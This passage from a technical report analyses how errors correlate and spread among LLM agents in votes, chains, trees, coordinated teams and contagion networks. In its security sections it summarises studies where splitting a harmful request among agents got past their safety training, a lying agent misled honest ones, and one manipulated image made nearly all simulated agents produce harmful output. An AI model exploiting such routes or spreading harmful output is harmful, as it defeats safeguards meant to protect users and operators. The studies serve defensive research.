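Chen then predicted β from the pairwise data. A statistical model with one shared factor, fitted to the average correlation between pairs, gave 2.1%. A more detailed one, fitted to every pair separately, gave 2.3%. The observed rate was more than twice as high, and the gap widened with the number of models. For two models there was no gap, because pairwise data describe a pair completely. The common-shock model would produce this pattern, because its β levels off at ρp as agents are added, while the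 β of the normal-distribution models Chen fitted keeps falling towards zero.

This finding rests on only 17 problems, about ten more than the seven or eight that the pairwise models predicted. For the one-factor model, Chen's 90% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted β is 1.7 to 3.4. An earlier version of the analysis found a 32-fold gap because it used the correlation between failures instead of the correlation between hidden scores, which the model requires. Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on a harder set of mathematics problems, where all 67 models missed the same 13 of 298, and on programming problems, where all 18 models tested missed the same 5 of 63.

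Whether all models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models chose the right answer. When 18 models answered 79 of these questions in their own words, all 18 got the same ten wrong. With four options, at least one model will usually guess right. If 52 models chose at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be about 1 in 3 million. A low β on a multiple-choice test therefore gives a company little assurance that its agents won't all fail together when they write code or send messages.

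Faults in a test can also inflate β. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the five that every model got wrong. One depended on a document that the models were not given, one was ambiguous and one concerned a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct answer was an option such as "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid. At least three of the five therefore provide little evidence about whether the models share a blind spot.

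### When diversity helps

The Colombian benchmark also shows how much shared errors can lower the accuracy of a majority vote. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, which is better than the average model, at about 75%, but worse than the best one. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models also differed widely in accuracy, as in the hazard-statement experiment, so weaker ones could outvote stronger ones. Correlation seems to be the larger problem, because 15 models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

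Chen tried to separate the two effects. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote on difficult questions scored on average 10 percentage points below the group's best member. But when Chen took six models of similar accuracy, a vote among three different ones beat a vote among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the gain was positive in all 60 data splits Chen tried. On the mathematics problems, where the models' errors overlapped more, the gain was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Diversity thus seems to help modestly when the members are about equally good.

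Choosing models from different developers is an unreliable way to get it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the chance that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

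Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models erred so often that much of the overlap would have occurred by chance, and a less accurate partner could cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

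Their formula implies that correlation matters more when failures are rare. With p = 0.001 for both agents and ρ = 0.1, the chance overlap p₁p₂ is 1 in 1,000,000, while the correlation term is about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all joint failures come from correlation, and halving ρ would almost halve them. For very reliable agents, finding partners that fail on different tasks therefore helps much more than it did in this experiment, but identifying those partners takes far more testing.

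A majority vote may reject the right answer even when some agents in a diverse group have found it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an additional model to find the steps at which the agents' reasoning diverged and decide which branch had the better evidence. On school-level mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, this recovered the correct answer about 65% of the time. Across four benchmarks and four ways of organising the agents, it was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Because the method chooses among the agents' existing lines of reasoning, it does not help when every agent is wrong.

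An operator can also change how many votes an action needs. Li and Hai tested this with committees of three to nine agents, giving different weights to approving something bad and rejecting something good. On their scale, majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the number of required approvals to suit the weights, while assuming the agents erred independently, lowered the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the measured correlations between errors lowered it further, to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from suiting the number of approvals to the weights, which doesn't require knowing how the agents' errors are related.

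When a single harmful act is unacceptable, diversity among agents doesn't protect a system if each agent can act on its own, but it helps if several agents must approve every action. Suppose each of three agents would wrongly approve a harmful action 10% of the time. All three would approve it 0.1% of the time if they err independently, 1.1% of the time in the common-shock model with ρ = 0.1, and 10% of the time if they are copies that always agree.

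## Errors in chains, trees and systems with a central coordinator

The agents described so far work side by side on the same task. In many other systems, each agent passes its work to the next, so a mistake becomes part of the next agent's input. The effect is easiest to calculate when messages flow in one direction, towards a final answer. An error can spread much further when agents influence each other repeatedly.

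### Errors along a chain

Suppose a document passes through ten hand-offs, each with a 2% chance of introducing an error. If the errors are independent and no agent corrects them, the chance that the final document contains an error is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. This is the same formula as for the chance that at least one agent fails, with hand-offs in place of agents.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for chains of LLM agents under attack. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every agent has the same error rate, and that a single error spoils the result. If later agents sometimes correct earlier mistakes, the formula gives an upper limit instead of the exact probability. Models from one family often share biases, so their errors are not independent, but this usually lowers the chance that at least one agent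 makes an error and spoils the result. Even without independence, the union bound limits the chance of a corrupted result to 20%.

If a check after each hand-off repairs half of the errors just made, the error rate per hand-off falls to 1% and the chance of a corrupted result to 9.6%. Checks help far more if they can also find old errors. Suppose each check has an even chance of repairing a corrupted document, whenever the error arose. If x is the chance that the document is corrupted before a hand-off, the chance after the hand-off and the check is

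0.5(x + 0.02(1 − x)).

Starting from a correct document, this never rises above 2%, however long the chain is.

In practice, errors seem to become harder to find as they move down a chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models pipelines of agents, such as a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer, where each agent sees only the previous agent's text and not the source documents. In experiments with financial figures, the chance that a false statement escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first hand-off to 89.3% at the last. A constant catch rate of one half would therefore underestimate detection at the start of such a pipeline and greatly overestimate it at the end, where a check finds only about one error in ten.

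When the message is a simple yes or no, a second error can reverse the first. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) model this case in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* using an agent's bias, which is its chance of being right minus its chance of being wrong. If each hand-off has probability ε of flipping the message, the bias is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each time. With ε = 2%, a message that starts out correct has a 17% chance of being wrong after ten hand-offs, slightly less than the 18% above. As the chain gets longer, this chance approaches 50%, the same as random guessing. They conclude that a chain is worth having only if the agents along it add new evidence.

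Under the same model, the average squared error of numerical estimates grows in proportion to the number of hand-offs. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, proved a similar result for one agent that makes a series of tool calls. The total distortion grows linearly with the number of calls, T, and with high probability it departs from that trend by no more than a multiple of √T, so the margin of uncertainty grows more slowly than the distortion itself. In experiments with three openly available models, the distortion followed this pattern, and re-grounding the agent about every nine steps was enough to control it.

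All these formulas treat agents as interchangeable, although some agents amplify errors in their input and others correct them. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to errors and used those responses to predict how errors would spread through six kinds of workflow. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. Rank correlation measures only how well a method orders the cases, so a designer could use these predictions to find the most fragile workflow but not to calculate its failure rate.

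### Trees of majority votes

A tree can remove errors that a chain would pass on. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in groups of three, and each group sends its majority answer up to the next level, where another vote combines the answers of three groups. By the binomial sum for majority votes, one level turns an error rate of p into

3p² − 2p³.

Each level reduces an error rate of p by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive whenever p is below 1/2. Over three levels, an initial error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, 0.23% and then 0.0016%, while an initial rate of 60% rises to 65%, 72% and then 80%. With p = 0.001 and independent errors, two levels and nine agents would reduce the error rate to about 1 in 37 billion.

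A single majority vote among the same agents would do even better. With 27 agents and p = 10%, the tree is wrong about once in 63,000 tasks and the single vote about once in 18 million. At least fourteen agents must be wrong for the single vote to fail, but eight can be enough for the tree to fail if they form majorities in the right groups. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a decision-maker who can use every message in the best possible way never does worse than one who sees only a summary of them.

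A tree is useful because one agent may be unable to read all the messages. An LLM can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. With a 200,000-token window and 1,000-token messages, a central agent could read at most 200 messages, too few for the company's thousand agents. In a tree, each agent reads only the messages from its own group.

But every level of a tree also adds messages that can go wrong. Liu and colleagues model this by flipping each message with probability ε. They also let the votes in each group share one outcome with probability ρ, as in the common-shock model. If p is the error rate at one level, the next level receives wrong answers at the rate r = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and its own error rate is

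ρr + (1 − ρ)(3r² − 2r³).

The table starts from an error rate of 10% and follows it up the tree. Votes are independent except in the fourth column.

| Level | No messages flipped | 2% flipped | 2% flipped, ρ = 0.1 | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% | 17% |
| 2 | 0.23% | 0.90% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.0016% | 0.24% | 0.70% | 25% |
| Limit | 0% | 0.13% | 0.39% | 50% |

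Liu and colleagues prove that one number decides between amplification and collapse. For groups of three, it is

α = (1 − 2ε)(1.5 − 0.5ρ).

α is the factor by which one level multiplies a very small bias. If α is 1 or less, the error rate approaches 50% as levels are added, however accurate the first agents are. If α is above 1, every initial error rate below 50% leads to the same limit, also below 50%. With independent votes, α falls to 1 when one message in six is wrong. With ρ = 0.5, it falls to 1 when one in ten is wrong. Larger groups can tolerate a higher share of wrong messages. For groups of five, the 1.5 becomes 1.875, and with independent votes α stays above 1 until about 23% of messages are wrong.

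A tree above the threshold can still increase errors. If 2% of messages are wrong and votes are independent, the error rate's limit is 0.13%. The company's agents have an error rate of 0.1%, which one level of voting would raise to 0.13%. Trees of this kind help mediocre agents, but very reliable agents need equally reliable messages to benefit.

The model also underestimates the effect of shared errors. If no messages are flipped, it predicts that a deep enough tree removes all errors for any ρ below 1, because it draws each group's shared outcome independently. But copies of one AI model in different branches will often get the same question wrong, and the tree's error rate then has the same floor as that of a large majority vote, ρp.

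Liu and colleagues also ask when a tree does better than a single agent with the same total compute. As long as the tree's bias is small, it grows in proportion to N^s, where N is the number of agents at the bottom and s is log α divided by the logarithm of the group size. For groups of three with perfect messages and independent votes, s is 0.37. A single agent's bias also grows as a power of its compute, and a tree can do better only if s is larger than the single agent's exponent. They tested these predictions in simulations of the model, which can confirm the mathematics but not whether the model fits LLM agents.

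### The coordinator as filter and weak point

Suppose the company adds a coordinator that reviews every action before it takes effect and blocks a fraction d of the harmful ones. If everything else is independent, the chance that at least one harmful act gets through is

1 − (1 − (1 − d)p)^N.

If each of a thousand agents independently has a probability p = 0.001 of committing a harmful act, the chance that at least one such act goes undetected is 63% without a coordinator, 39% if the coordinator detects half of the harmful acts, 9.5% if it detects 90%, and 1% if it detects 99%. A coordinator that runs the same model as the workers may do worse than its average detection rate suggests, because it tends to miss the mistakes it would have made itself.

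Coordinators usually assign work as well as check it. Suppose that on one task in a thousand the coordinator gives a harmful instruction and all thousand workers follow it. If it catches 90% of the workers' errors on other tasks, some harm occurs on 9.6% of tasks, still far below the 63% without a coordinator. But the average number of harmful acts per task is about 1.1, slightly more than the average of 1 without a coordinator. Whether the coordinator makes the system safer therefore depends on whether the operator counts tasks with harm or harmful acts. Even perfect detection of the workers' errors would leave the average at 1, so to lower it further the company would also have to check the coordinator's instructions.

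*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared types of failure across 851 logs of multi-agent runs. Failures to verify the work were unusually common in systems with a central coordinator, while agents in layered pipelines disproportionately withheld information or ignored what they had received. Different software frameworks tend to use different topologies, so the frameworks might have caused these differences. To check this, the paper also compared four topologies within one framework, and it reports broadly the same associations.

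### Comparing architectures at equal cost

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of these designs. The current version tests 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, whose tasks include web browsing, financial analysis, software engineering and planning in the game Minecraft. Every architecture had the same tools, prompts and total limit on reasoning tokens. Kim and Liu summarized an earlier version, with 180 configurations, for Google Research in January 2026.

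One of the five architectures is a single agent. In the "independent" architecture, several agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The "centralized" architecture has a coordinator that directs the agents and checks their work. In the "decentralized" architecture, all agents debate one another. The "hybrid" architecture combines a central coordinator with some direct communication between agents.

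Kim and colleagues estimated "trace-level error amplification", which is meant to measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. They based the estimates on the number of tokens in execution traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did, with the value for a single agent set at 1. The table shows these estimates alongside average success rates. The last column gives each architecture's failure rate divided by that of a single agent.

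| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Average success rate | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, so the figure of 17.2 does not mean that they fail 17 times as often. Decentralized teams had more trace-level amplification than centralized ones but completed slightly more tasks.

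Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict performance after controlling for other measures, such as the language model's capability and coordination overhead (p = 0.658). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but not after correcting for the 19 coefficients tested. These results are only weak evidence that amplification is unimportant, because Kim and colleagues used one value per architecture for all benchmarks. With only five values, a regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of other differences between architectures.

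The choice of task made a much larger difference. On financial analysis, a centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%, and every other multi-agent design gained at least 57%. On Minecraft planning, independent agents lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and every other design lost at least 39%. Agents can research a company's filings and its news coverage in parallel, but crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used much of their budget dividing up work that one agent could do alone. Across all benchmarks, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

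Architectures in which a coordinator or a debate checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The hybrid design also introduced new errors, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams. In a small test on web browsing, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than the reverse for all three developers' models. The differences were only 2 to 5 percentage points, but they don't support always using the strongest model as the coordinator.

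Most of the teams had three agents, plus a coordinator in some designs. A smaller experiment went up to nine agents, where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The number of reasoning turns grew faster than the number of agents, so each agent in a larger team had less of the fixed budget for reasoning. The results therefore provide little evidence about systems of hundreds of agents or about teams whose budget grows with their size.

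The study also measured task errors, which are different from harm. An agent can fail to craft an object in Minecraft without harming anyone, and it can cause harm by correctly carrying out a criminal's request.

### Whether topology matters more than the model

In May 2026, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues argued in *Position* that the safety of a multi-agent system depends on its interaction topology, not on the scale or alignment of its models. Their main evidence is an experiment with 5,760 invented credit applications. Four copies of one model played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each copy read the application and all earlier opinions, and the last copy made the decision.

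With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 possible orders. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text also gives narrower ranges for both models. The order effect is large in both sets of figures, so a bank that tested only one order would know little about how the same agents behave in another.

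Replacing the 3B model with the 70B one removed almost two-thirds of the spread, so the data do not support the stronger claim that topology matters more than the model. The model mattered even more when the four agents gave their opinions separately and a fifth acted as judge. With this topology, the 3B model approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Only the 70B model still clearly distinguished between risky and safe applicants, approving 75% of those with low scores and 90% of those with high ones, or 82% overall.

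All 24 orders of the agents form the same graph, but they differ in which role speaks first and which makes the final decision. The approval rate also doesn't measure error, because Bajaj and colleagues did not set out to define a correct lending rule.

They also argue that larger models defer more to earlier opinions. Their evidence is that the 70B agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 90% for the small model. But copies of one model often agree without communicating, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show deference. The 22-point order effect is better evidence that later agents followed earlier ones.

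In the study by Kim and colleagues, a regression using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in success rates on held-out configurations. Adding the coordination measures and their interactions raised this to 37.3%. The choice of architecture can still matter a great deal for a particular task. The study's equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but for three newer models on web browsing it always predicted the hybrid design, which was never the best.

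Security experiments have also had mixed results. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested how agents' roles, connections and shared memory affect whether a malicious user can get them to carry out harmful requests. Most multi-agent designs were easier to misuse than a single agent, probably in part because an agent that receives only a fragment of a harmful request may not recognize its purpose. Some designs were safer than a single agent, however, and a topology that was among the safest in one setting could be the riskiest in another. Newer models with stronger safety training mostly resisted misuse in every design, while weaker ones became much easier to exploit in some designs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent LLM systems, concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the agents' roles and the property to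 be protected.

In the misuse experiments, dividing work among specialists sometimes made the agents better at legitimate tasks and much more likely to complete harmful ones. So a company also cannot judge a system's security by its success on ordinary tasks.

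## Errors that spread between connected agents

In a chain or tree, a mistake travels towards the final answer and passes each agent at most once. If agents can reply to one another or edit the same files, one agent's mistake can mislead several others, and each of those can mislead more. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) adapts epidemiologists' equations for this kind of growth to a false claim that spreads among LLM agents.

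### The reproduction number

Suppose one agent wrongly reports that a customer has asked for an account to be deleted. Niu and colleagues sort agents into four states based on what their messages show about the claim: not having received it, having received it without using it, acting on it or passing it on, and having rejected it. An agent that adopted the claim can correct itself later, but the same claim can mislead it again if the correction drops out of its memory.

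If all agents and links are alike, two numbers are enough to describe how the claim spreads. The adoption probability, a, is the chance that an agent receiving the claim adopts it. The exposure per link, τ, is the average number of times that an agent in error sends the claim along one link before correcting itself. If every agent has d links, one agent in error at the start of an outbreak leads an average of about aτd others into the same error. This average is the reproduction number, R.

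When R is 0.5, ten errors lead to about five more, then two or three, and the outbreak dies out. When R is 2, ten errors lead to twenty more and then forty, until few agents remain that the claim could still mislead. The threshold between dying out and spreading is R = 1. Because R is a product, halving both the adoption probability and the time agents take to correct themselves cuts it to a quarter. Checking facts in advance also lowers R, which falls by half if half of the agents already know that the claim is false.

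In most graphs some agents have more links than others, and the largest eigenvalue of the graph, λ, takes the place of d:

R = aτλ.

λ measures how strongly the graph multiplies something that spreads along its links. One way to find it is to write a 1 beside every agent and then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In a connected graph, the total ends up growing by an average factor of λ per step. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) reports that across many models of how viruses spread, the graph affects the threshold only through λ. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) restates the condition as a limit on the spreading rate, which in the notation used here means that an outbreak dies out if aτ is below 1/λ.

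The table shows how λ depends on the number of agents. The last two columns assume that aτ is 0.05, which would be the case if, for example, an agent in error sends the claim to a given neighbour one time in ten and the neighbour believes it half the time.

| Graph | λ | R for 1,000 agents | R exceeds 1 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.1 | no number of agents |
| Every agent has d links | d | 0.05d | more than 20 links each |
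| Star | √(N − 1) | 1.6 | more than 401 agents |
| Complete graph | N − 1 | 50 | more than 21 agents |

The star and the complete graph thus each have a critical size, above which errors can keep spreading instead of dying out. A pilot with ten fully connected agents would have an R of 0.45, and its operators would see every error die out. A group of a thousand of the same agents, also fully connected, would have an R of 50.

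If the initial errors of the company's thousand agents are independent, at least one agent makes such an error on 63% of tasks. The error usually wouldn't spread in a ring, but in a complete graph it would mislead about fifty other agents in the first step alone. A majority of a thousand independent agents would almost never be wrong on the same task, but in a complete graph this could happen on more than half of all tasks.

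### Where the approximation is poor

The formula treats every link as a chance to mislead someone new, but every agent misled by a neighbour has at least one link to an agent that was already in error. This matters most on a ring, where an outbreak can grow only at its two ends. If each agent has a 90% chance of misleading each neighbour and corrected agents stay corrected, R is 1.8, yet one error misleads only 18 other agents on average, however large the ring. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* proves that the average size of an outbreak on a ring stays constant as agents are added, even when R is above 1.

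The star's critical size also depends on whether corrected agents can be misled again. With 401 agents, a central agent in error misleads 20 of the 400 outer agents on average, and those 20 together mislead the centre once on average. One error at the centre therefore leads to one more on average, which is why R is 1. But this requires the centre to have corrected itself in the meantime and then be misled by the same claim again. If corrected agents stay corrected, an error at the centre misleads about 5% of the outer agents in a star of any size and then stops spreading, so 401 is not a critical size. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* confirms that such a star has no sharp threshold.

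An R below 1 is therefore better evidence that errors will stay contained than an R above 1 is that they will spread widely.

### Links for accuracy and links for containment

Agents communicate because they can correct one another, so cutting links reduces this benefit. Niu and colleagues model it by having each agent take a majority vote among its own opinion and those of its neighbours, assuming that all opinions are independent and equally reliable. Each agent then needs at least k neighbours to be right often enough. Since λ is at least the smallest number of links any agent has, R is at least aτk in every graph that is accurate enough. If aτk is 1 or more, no graph can be both accurate enough and safe from outbreaks. If it is below 1, the safest graph that is accurate enough gives every agent exactly k links, provided that such a graph exists.

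In one example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time on their own, and each needs links to at least 16 others to be right 90% of the time. The exposure per link is 0.12. If agents adopt one in six of the false claims they receive, R stays below 1 even in the complete graph. If they adopt one in three, a regular graph needs between 16 and 24 links per agent to reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. If they adopt two in three, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, so no graph can do both.

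With reliable agents, there is much less conflict between making the majority accurate and keeping R low. When p = 0.001, an agent needs only four neighbours for its majority to be wrong less than once in a million tasks, which gives R = 0.2 at aτ = 0.05. This again assumes independent errors. In the common-shock model with ρ = 0.1, no number of neighbours brings the majority's error rate below 1 in 10,000, and every added link still raises R.

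The theorem's accuracy condition also assumes that agents follow the majority of their neighbours, while its containment condition assumes that a single neighbour can convince them. These assumptions are in tension, because an agent that consistently followed the majority would ignore a false claim from only one neighbour.

Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks of false claims among 32 agents and counted an outbreak as large if at least seven agents adopted the claim. When agents adopted one in three false claims, the share of large outbreaks rose from 4.6% with 16 links per agent (R = 0.64) to 19.6% with 30 links (R = 1.2). When they adopted two in three, the same increase in links raised the share from 26.6% (R = 1.28) to 58.4% (R = 2.4). In groups this small, the risk of a large outbreak rises gradually with R instead of jumping at R = 1.

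These results assume that a new link carries as much traffic as the existing ones. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, adding links spreads the same messages over more recipients. Niu and colleagues prove that, for any graph, R then equals the adoption probability times the total exposure that one agent causes, so density no longer affects the threshold. Density can still affect how far an outbreak goes. In simulations with a fixed number of messages per agent and an R of 1.2, the share of large outbreaks ranged from 15.8% to 28.2% depending on the degree.

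The critical sizes of 21 and 401 therefore apply only where communication grows with the number of links. A shared file or message board works this way, because an agent can reach every reader by writing one entry. Private messages between agents that have a token limit are closer to the fixed budget.

Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of grok-4.3, a model from xAI, on 36 invented questions with two possible answers. They planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.667 neighbours in a ring, 1.333 when each agent had four links and 1.667 in the complete graph. In all three graphs, a third of the neighbours who saw the false answer adopted it, so the increase came entirely from the larger number of neighbours.

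We can learn little from the experiment about how gullible LLMs are, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its sources were. The agent's own source was 74% to 90% reliable, and the neighbour's report was 80% reliable. The model followed the more reliable source in every case, and answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six sources were less than 80% reliable, so the design led to an adoption rate of one third. On the 12 questions where the researchers let the claim spread further, it reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser graphs. In the complete graph, the claim always stopped spreading after one step, although R was above 1, because it had already reached every agent that could adopt it.

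### Agents that yield only to several neighbours

Some agents may adopt a claim only when several neighbours hold it. Sociologists call this complex contagion, and it can reverse the effect of adding links. Suppose an agent adopts a claim once at least a third of its neighbours hold it. The ring, which was the safest graph in the earlier table, then becomes the most dangerous. Each agent on a ring has only two neighbours, so a single error eventually spreads to every agent. In a complete graph of a thousand agents, 333 would have to be wrong at the start for the error to spread.

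How errors spread depends on whether agents respond to the share of their neighbours that are wrong or to the number. The table gives the chance that all thousand of the company's agents end up wrong on a task, assuming that their first errors are independent, p is 0.001 and nobody corrects an error.

| An agent yields to | Ring | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| Any one neighbour | 63% | 63% |
| A third of its neighbours | 63% | practically never |
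| Two neighbours | practically never | 26% |

Under the one-third rule, the complete graph is safe only if the agents' first errors are independent. If a shared cause misled 333 agents at once, all the others would adopt their error.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how LLMs respond to the number of peers who hold a belief. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the prediction, and asked it to adopt or decline. The probability of adoption stayed low until the number of accepting peers neared a threshold, then rose steeply. For a plausible temperature, the threshold was three peers if the model believed they were experts and more than nine if it believed they were unreliable. The agent's instructions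 had an even larger effect. Agents told to be extremely trusting adopted any claim after one endorsement, and agents told to be highly sceptical never adopted one.

Because there were always ten peers, the experiment could not show whether the model responds to the share of peers making a claim or to their number. Banerjee and Moghaddas assumed it was the share when they simulated 30 connected agents, using a real call to the model for each decision. In a ring-like graph where an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of one another, the belief reached 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in a random graph with the same number of links. An agent in a tightly knit group is more likely to hear the same claim from several neighbours. When one neighbour is enough to persuade an agent, this repetition has no added effect, and the claim usually spreads faster through a random graph.

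A belief was also much harder to dislodge from the simulated agents than to establish, and this difference was largest for the least plausible claims. The researchers added permanent believers, agents that never gave up the belief, until every agent had adopted it. They then removed the permanent believers one by one, and the other agents kept believing even after the last one was gone. The results held with a second model and with predictions about commuting times, but both models are small and the agents could answer only with a single word. If larger systems behave the same way, removing the source of a false belief may do nothing to dislodge it from the other agents.

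Whether agents imitate the agents they observe can depend on the task. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), LLM agents played repeated games in which each could see some of the others' past moves. In five games, they moved towards the choices they observed, most strongly where a good outcome required agreement. In a game that rewarded choosing differently, they moved away from those choices. A link between agents can therefore spread an error in one task and discourage it in another.

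### Experiments on topology

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how one lying agent affects five honest ones in different graphs. All six ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The honest agents answered each question alone and then reconsidered over nine rounds of messages from their neighbours, while the liar argued for a false answer. Before any messages, the honest agents' accuracy was about 94% on factual statements, 64% on commonsense questions and 87% on school mathematics. The table shows their accuracy after the last round.

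| Graph | Factual statements | Commonsense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Ring | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| "Star" | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Complete graph | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

Yu, Wang and colleagues conclude that highly connected systems are more vulnerable, but their data only partly support this. The complete graph has the most links, yet it did second best on factual statements and best on mathematics. The liar's position probably matters as much as the number of links. The paper's graph measurements imply that the liar was at one end of the chain but at the centre of the "star", whose outer agents were also joined in a ring. Only one honest agent heard the liar directly in the chain, while all five did in the "star" and the complete graph. The liar was one of each honest agent's three neighbours in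 the "star" and one of five in the complete graph. If agents respond to the share of neighbours who disagree with them, the complete graph should do better than the "star", as it did on all three sets of questions.

With five liars, accuracy on mathematics in the complete graph fell to 44%, compared with 89% without any. Dense connections seem to reduce the influence of a single liar but increase that of a group. Adding honest agents did not reliably improve accuracy. When their number rose from seven to nine, accuracy on factual statements in the star network fell from 74.9% to 71.1%.

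The graph hardly mattered for other kinds of content. When the attacker tried to persuade the others that a prejudiced statement was unbiased, the honest agents recognized the prejudice at least 99.6% of the time in every graph. In another test, one honest agent faced five that produced harmful text, and its messages contained almost none of it. In terms of the contagion model, the adoption probability was close to zero, which keeps R low whatever λ is. The models had presumably learned from safety training to reject offensive material but not ordinary falsehoods.

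Links between agents can spread correct answers as well as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave six GPT-3.5 agents questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and removed links step by step, from a fully connected graph to a chain. They forced one agent to give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on another 500 that the group had got wrong. A measure of how often the wrong answer changed the group's decision was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full graph. The same measure for the right answer was 10.5% higher in the full graph than in the chain. Accuracy was highest with a moderate number of links.

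This agrees with the trade-off that Niu and colleagues later derived, but the best density of links will differ between systems. A group whose members are usually right gains more from spreading their answers than a group whose members are often wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate.

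### Behaviour that spreads between models

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the best-known demonstration of contagion among AI agents, simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs and shared images. All ran LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that reads both text and images. A single manipulated image given to one agent led almost all of them to produce harmful output within 27 to 31 rounds.

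Their mathematical model has the same threshold as the one above. In each round, half of the agents ask questions and the other half answer, and only a questioner can infect its partner. If β is the chance that it does so and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, an infected agent asks about 1/(2γ) questions before recovering, so

R = β/(2γ).

Gu and colleagues prove that the infection dies out if β is at most 2γ, that is, if R is at most 1. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R. Every agent has one conversation per round however many agents there are, so N does not affect R, only how long the infection takes to spread. That time grows with the logarithm of N, so adding agents gives defenders very little extra time. For example, if infection always succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 rounds more than infecting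 a million.

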